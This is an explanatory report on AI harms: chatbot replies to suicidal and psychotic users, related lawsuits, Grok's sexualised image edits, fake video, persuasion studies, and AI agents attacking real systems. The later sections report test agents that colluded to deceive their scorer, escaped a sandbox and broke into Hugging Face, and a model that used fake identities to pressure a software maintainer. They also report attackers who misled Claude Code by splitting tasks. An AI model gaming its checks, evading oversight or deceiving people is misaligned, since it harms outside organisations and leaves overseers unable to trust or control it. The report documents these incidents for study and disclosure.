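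Two researchers checked by hand every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed that 69 were suicidal. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven. It encouraged the user after a third of the 82 messages about violence, by the paper's main count, although one passage gives 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

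These logs are evidence that dangerous replies happen, but not of how often, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. Medical records give a rough idea of frequency. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI use, and classed 28 of them as cases of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot had made it harder for the patient to tell what was real. Those 28 were 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). In 18 cases the chatbot reinforced ideas that were already distorted, in six it became the object of the delusion, in three it triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person, and in one it helped build the delusion.

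The true number is probably higher, because the study could count only patients whose clinicians had asked about AI and recorded the answer. Most worryingly, 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, suggests that such people may be especially vulnerable. They are also hard to protect, because a warning aimed at people with a diagnosis would not reach them.

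A separate team of psychiatrists tested ChatGPT with 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and compared the replies with those to 79 ordinary statements (The Washington Times, 2026). Every version they tested often replied inappropriately. The free version was 26 times more likely to do so when the statement was psychotic than when it was ordinary (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*). The study measured the quality of the replies, not their effect on patients.

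### Trials with ordinary users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

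The differences between conditions were small. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users did a little better than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

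The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot establish how ChatGPT affected the participants overall. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day, far shorter than the long sessions in the chat logs.

Other studies fill some of these gaps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked daily to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a British trial that gave 2,028 adults chatbots with different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour. The effects depended on both the strength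 of this behaviour and repeated use.

The signs are worse over a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and the study was not an experiment.

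Judging by these trials, a few minutes of chatbot use a day seems to do most adults little harm. None of the trials included people in a crisis, and researchers could not ethically give a suicidal person a flattering chatbot to study the effect.

### From small percentages to large numbers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of the company's users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so even a tiny percentage of users is a great many people.

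| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures are also uncertain, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare condition. Suppose 400,000 users were really planning suicide, and the software found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, and the total would still come to 1.2 million. The software could also miss people, since those in despair often use euphemisms.

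The estimate of 1.2 million users a week measures distress, whatever its cause. Many of these people would have been suicidal even if ChatGPT had never existed, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To count the people harmed, OpenAI would need to know how many received a bad reply and how many of those became worse because of it. The proportion harmed is unknown, but if it were one in a thousand, that would be 1,200 people a week.

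The same post contains better evidence about the effects of not testing. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the version of GPT-5 released in August complied with OpenAI's standards 27% of the time, and the new version complied 92% of the time. For suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these scores do not reflect everyday use, and it wrote the standards itself. Outside clinicians found a smaller improvement. They judged that the new version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the company made large gains within about ten weeks of the August release. It did not add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models until then.

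### Raine v. OpenAI and related cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death among their claims. They allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's most self-destructive thoughts. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, they also allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have stopped such conversations.

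The complaint also alleges that before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release it ahead of Google's Gemini. The sycophantic update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before it. Even if the family proves that OpenAI cut the testing short, it may have to show that longer testing would have made a difference. The April 2025 episode supports both sides. More weeks of tests that did not measure sycophancy might have found nothing, but testers with time for very long conversations might well have noticed the problem.

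OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, citing NBC News, the company told the court that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and similar conduct contributed to his death, to the extent that anything can be called a cause of it. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it cannot control everything a determined user does. It will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a teenager talking to ChatGPT about suicide, since its own safety tests already included questions on the subject.

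In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 such suits in San Francisco and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Of the eight suits described in the petition for coordination, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four invoke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). No verdict had been reported by early December.

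IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more lawsuits, filed in October 2026, concerning a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide and two adults who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic. In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI replied that it had since discontinued the model. *Исследование* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, reports that the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, settled on undisclosed terms, so that case left causation unresolved.

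Some plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against others. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police, because it judged the threat was not imminent and credible. She opened a second account. Altman later apologised for not alerting the authorities. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI argued it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. On 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed and ordered most of them made public (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026).

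### The dispute over causation

In most of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, the patient's ideas were already distorted, which supports the view that illness comes first and the chatbot becomes part of it. A Russian expert quoted in Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) insists that AI cannot make a healthy person paranoid, but the researchers judged that in three cases it had triggered symptoms in someone previously well. A chatbot also does harm if it turns a passing suspicion into a firm delusion, even if it did not cause the suspicion.

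Individual cases seldom show whether a chatbot caused or worsened psychosis, because people who become psychotic usually have several problems at once. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

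There is also evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved after using a therapy chatbot, compared with people on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for treatment, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. About a third of Americans aged 18 to 24 have asked a chatbot for help with their mental health, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). Those who had were more likely to be depressed or anxious, as one would expect of people seeking help. They were also more likely to turn to friends or family, but no more likely to see a professional.

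A chatbot that refused all talk of suicide might therefore leave some people with nobody to talk to in the middle of the night. Nobody has shown whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to. The benefits are a good reason to allow such conversations, but developers still have no excuse for failing to test them.

The GPT-4o update could provide better evidence on causation. Within a week, OpenAI moved its users to a more sycophantic model and back, for reasons unrelated to their mental health. If sycophancy worsens crises, signs of distress should have risen during those days and fallen afterwards. A delusion may take weeks to develop, so finding no change would prove little, but a clear rise would be hard to explain otherwise. OpenAI has the records needed to check. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data of this kind with independent researchers, including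 borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

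## How can a release damage public information?

A flattering chatbot mainly harms the person who uses it and those close to them. AI systems can also damage public information, the shared supply of news, pictures and argument that people rely on to know what is happening. This can happen in four ways:

- Fabrication. Someone makes a realistic image or video of an event that never took place.
- Confident error. An assistant answers an honest question wrongly, in the same assured tone it uses for correct answers.
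- Persuasion at scale. A campaign or company uses a chatbot to argue with a great many people at once.
- Flooding. Someone publishes so much machine-written text that readers and search engines have trouble finding anything else.

### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began sending short requests to Grok's public X account to alter photographs of real women and children, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. It usually refused to produce nudity but would put the person in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Users asked for transparent bikinis, or for women wearing only tape or dental floss.

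On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, about 14 times as many.

The most obvious missing safeguard was a rule against putting real people in revealing clothing. X introduced one for Grok's account in mid-January, about two weeks after the surge began, and could probably have done so before launch. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok was also short of safety staff, with a team of two or three people for most of 2025.

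The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks in their own services. X had published three annual reports under this law, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She believes the company left out guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

### Counting the images

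The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Another 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

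The 101 are part of the 12,995. With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the total of 3 million. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000, but that is the middle of the range, and the true number could be lower.

The estimate of three million sexualised images depends more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. CCDH did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of fictional people. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) points out that CCDH also did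 not say how many images were made without consent.

The New York Times made its own estimate by running 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checking a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two estimates cover different groups of people, but both run into the millions. The scale on which Grok published sexualised images is therefore well documented, but the number of real people depicted is unknown.

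Grok generated a picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. Few people who saw it can have thought it was a real photograph, but it still humiliated her. Fabricated images can damage public life without deceiving anyone if women in particular come to expect this treatment when they post a photograph or run for office.

### What X changed and what regulators decided

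On 8 January, X restricted image-making with Grok on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, it stopped Grok's account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. It blocked newly generated images of that kind only in countries where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, Reuters found in February that Grok would sexualise a picture even when the user said the person had not consented.

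Regulators have acted much more slowly than the images spread. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that the deepfakes had broken the country's privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January and had not reached a provisional finding by its last update in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

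The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but that was before the scandal and for other matters, such as X's paid verification ticks. A new EU ban on "nudifier" systems has just taken effect. It covers tools that produce sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle doubts that a new law will achieve much if the Commission does not enforce the existing one.

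In the United States, Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, the parent company of xAI and X. They allege that it lacked adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

### Fabricated news video

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It produces realistic video with sound from a written description, which makes it better suited to faking news than Grok, whose pictures were rarely meant to pass as news. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that were already circulating. Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of them (80%), 11 on the first attempt. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Sora 2 put a visible watermark on its videos, but the analysts removed it within minutes using a free tool.

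The test measures how easily a determined person could get past Sora 2's refusals at that time, not how many people tried or whether anyone believed the results. Twenty claims chosen by the testers are also a small and unrepresentative sample, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data on false claims to AI companies. Even so, Sora 2 made videos illustrating most of the false claims, so its safeguards against this use were weak.

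### Errors in news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and out-of-date facts, appeared in 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The assistants declined to answer only about one question in 200, so users got little warning that an answer might be wrong.

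The headline figure of 45% includes answers with accurate facts but a bad citation, so 20% is a better guide to the share of answers that were false. The study had no comparison group, so it does not establish whether assistants are worse than the sources people would otherwise use, such as a friend or a social media feed. It also did not measure what readers came to believe. A smaller BBC study published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, but its questions and sample were different, so the two figures do not show a trend. Developers have replaced the models several times since the answers were collected in mid-2025, and today's error rates may be quite different.

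### Persuasion in conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could beat skilled people at changing minds. In four experiments, they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or an AI system, assigned at random, and participants were not told which. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

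The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
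| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that included the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

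The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

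Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This makes the errors in news answers look more serious, because people who can't detect errors depend on the developer to prevent them. A developer testing for manipulation before release would therefore need to check accuracy as well as persuasiveness.

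In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. The donations in this experiment went to a good cause, but a fraudster could use the same skill.

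The effects faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. But people may talk to chatbots many times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or add to it.

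The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger. Outside a study, many would have left the conversation. The experiments show that AI is more persuasive than experts once a text conversation is under way, but persuasiveness is only one of the conditions for changing public opinion.

### Machine-written text in bulk

A language model can write an article for a fraction of a penny, so the cost of writing no longer limits how much text a propagandist or advertiser can publish. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the new English-language articles in a large sample from the web, but that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Both figures depend on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes. If the figures are roughly right, most AI-written articles don't reach readers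 through search.

False claims published in bulk may reach readers through chatbots, which search the web and summarise what they find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human visitors. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a far lower figure, about 5%, and concluded that the problem arose mainly with obscure questions on which reliable sites had published little. Differences in the questions used probably explain much of the gap. Publishing false claims in bulk seems to do most damage on subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, such as a rumour that is a few hours old.

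### The liar's dividend

Fabrication also helps people who want to deny something true. If everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

People do make such claims. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving features might be deepfakes, but the judge was not persuaded. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there.

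Evidence that the tactic works is more mixed. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. The denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched a video of it.

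Video therefore still worked as proof, but the researchers collected their data before tools like Sora 2 existed. People who have since seen many convincing fake videos may be more willing to believe a denial. Repeating the video experiment now would be a simple way to test this.

### The objection that the fears are overblown, and recent elections

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that generative AI would change little. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and most people saw few of them. A small minority, who often already agreed with the message, accounted for most of the consumption. On this view, demand and distribution are the limits, so a propagandist who can make a thousand times more articles still has to get somebody to read them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that for mass persuasion the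 number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Elections in 2023 and 2024 mostly support the objection. Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which an opposition leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but many other things could explain the loss. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won easily. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections during 2024 and found no intention to deceive in half of them. In the deceptive cases, they judged that someone could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

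These findings are weaker evidence about persuasion by chatbots. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. But the participants were volunteers, so the results model what a campaign might achieve if it could get voters to talk to its chatbot.

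The objection is also weaker when the AI developer controls the distribution. xAI had built Grok into a social network where millions of people would see its pictures. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to consult general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If the developer of one of these systems introduced a political slant, by accident or on purpose, it would already have a large and willing audience, which a propagandist with a website has to attract.

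The US midterms of 3 November 2026 were a harder test than the 2024 elections because they were the first nationwide American vote after the release of Sora 2. To find out whether fakes or chatbots changed a result, researchers would need to know who saw the fakes, who discussed the candidates with a chatbot, and whether those people voted differently from otherwise similar people. Counting the fakes that spread during the campaign would not be enough.

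A rough calculation suggests that the effect on an election would be hard to detect. If a tenth of voters had one persuasive conversation with an AI several months before the election, and it left them 1.9 points more favourable to a policy, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average across all voters would move by about 0.2 points. That change is too small for an opinion poll to detect and would matter only in a very close race. A conversation in the last week of the campaign would have a larger effect, because less of the effect would have worn off by election day.

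## What harm can AI agents and AI-assisted attackers do to computer systems?

Unlike a fake video, an AI agent with a route into a computer network can do damage without an audience. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

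OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to find out the most its models could do. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), so some were probably impossible.

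The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments to help the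 others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not do. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to get around.

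Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected passwords and copied some users' private data, including a 731-megabyte file. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Altered models or datasets could have spread the damage to everyone who downloaded them.

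Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. In May, agents started leaving each other notes during training, and by the end of the month an internal team had noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the software store, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents found another route within two days.

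Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later it disclosed the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and told the public the next day. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network had triggered the alert that led to this discovery. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

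The independent inquiry had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the research model, and relied for much of the reading on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, but it may have left some out.

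### Incidents at other developers and testers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their records. The table lists their findings and two related cases. Its sources are the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and disclosures by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

| Who ran the agents | What the agents did in 2026 | How many agents or runs | Known harm |
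|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | About 700 agents, out of tens of thousands | Stolen code, passwords and private data; servers rebuilt |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | 6 of 141,006 runs | Unauthorised access to working systems |
| Google | Broke into three companies | Not reported | Unauthorised access |
| Meta | Broke into one company | Not reported | Unauthorised access |
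| OpenAI | Entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Not reported | No personal information accessed |
| AISI | Targeted real people and organisations | 10 of 122 runs | None known |

Anthropic's figure works out to about one break-in per 23,500 runs. That rate is low, but developers run a great many tests, and a million runs at that rate would include about 43 break-ins. AISI's rate of 8% is nearly 2,000 times higher, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins in runs where the model could have reached the internet, while AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test. According to Out-Law, AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there.

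AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve some data. When its first attempts failed, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. It called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued across the seven models it tested.

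One contractor, Irregular, ran the tests that led to the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test environment connected to the internet. Irregular said that the Meta incident had the same cause. The incidents show that models from three developers attacked real organisations when a test environment made it possible. Because the developers shared a contractor, the incidents aren't evidence that each developer made a separate mistake.

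Victims often learned of the attacks late or from someone else. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed, according to the website The State of AI. Google disclosed its break-ins four months later, in response to questions from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, but Australians heard about it on 24 September, and their prime minister complained about the delay. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. There have probably been more break-ins than are known, because a developer has to search its own logs to find them.

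### Harm before release

Most of these agents were in training or testing when they acted. Keeping a model from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, whose main attacker was a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Hugging Face also had no chance to prepare, whereas defenders at least learn from a public launch that a new model exists.

Testing can be more dangerous than release because developers often turn safeguards off for tests. After the break-in, OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym tasks with the standing instructions and software of its commercial coding product. The models tried to compromise outside systems less than 1% as often as they did in the simpler setup OpenAI uses for research. This preliminary result, which comes from OpenAI itself, suggests that customers were using a safer system than the one used for research.

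Developers need to run some tests with the safeguards off to learn what a criminal could do with stolen weights or after defeating the filters. A dangerous capability test therefore needs stronger containment than a commercial product. OpenAI's sandbox relied on a software store that many agents shared, and once agents took control of the store, they could use it to communicate and to get out of the sandbox. OpenAI now plans several independent barriers, so that one compromised service should not open a path to the internet. It also paused training twice while it tightened its controls.

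Better containment would not be enough if staff still let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's did on 27 June.

### Human attackers with AI help

Withholding a model gives some protection against deliberate misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding product, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

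Claude also made the attackers' job harder by inventing some credentials and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims, but it did not publish the technical traces that would have let outside experts check its claims. The misuse is documented, but the group's identity and the estimate of 80% to 90% are Anthropic's own judgements.

AISI measures how much of such an operation a model can manage alone. In its main simulation, the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company's network.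 Three months after that report, however, agents got far into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company with working defences.

OpenAI concluded from the break-in that criminals will deliberately build groups of cooperating agents. In August it joined Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The warning is a forecast, and some signatories sell the defences they recommend.

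### The encryption warnings of December 2026

An AI system that could break encryption would threaten far more people than a break-in at one company. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and it protects bank payments, email and private messages. It relies on mathematical problems that today's computers would take far too long to solve in practice. A faster way to solve one of those problems could expose the data of everyone whose encryption relies on it.

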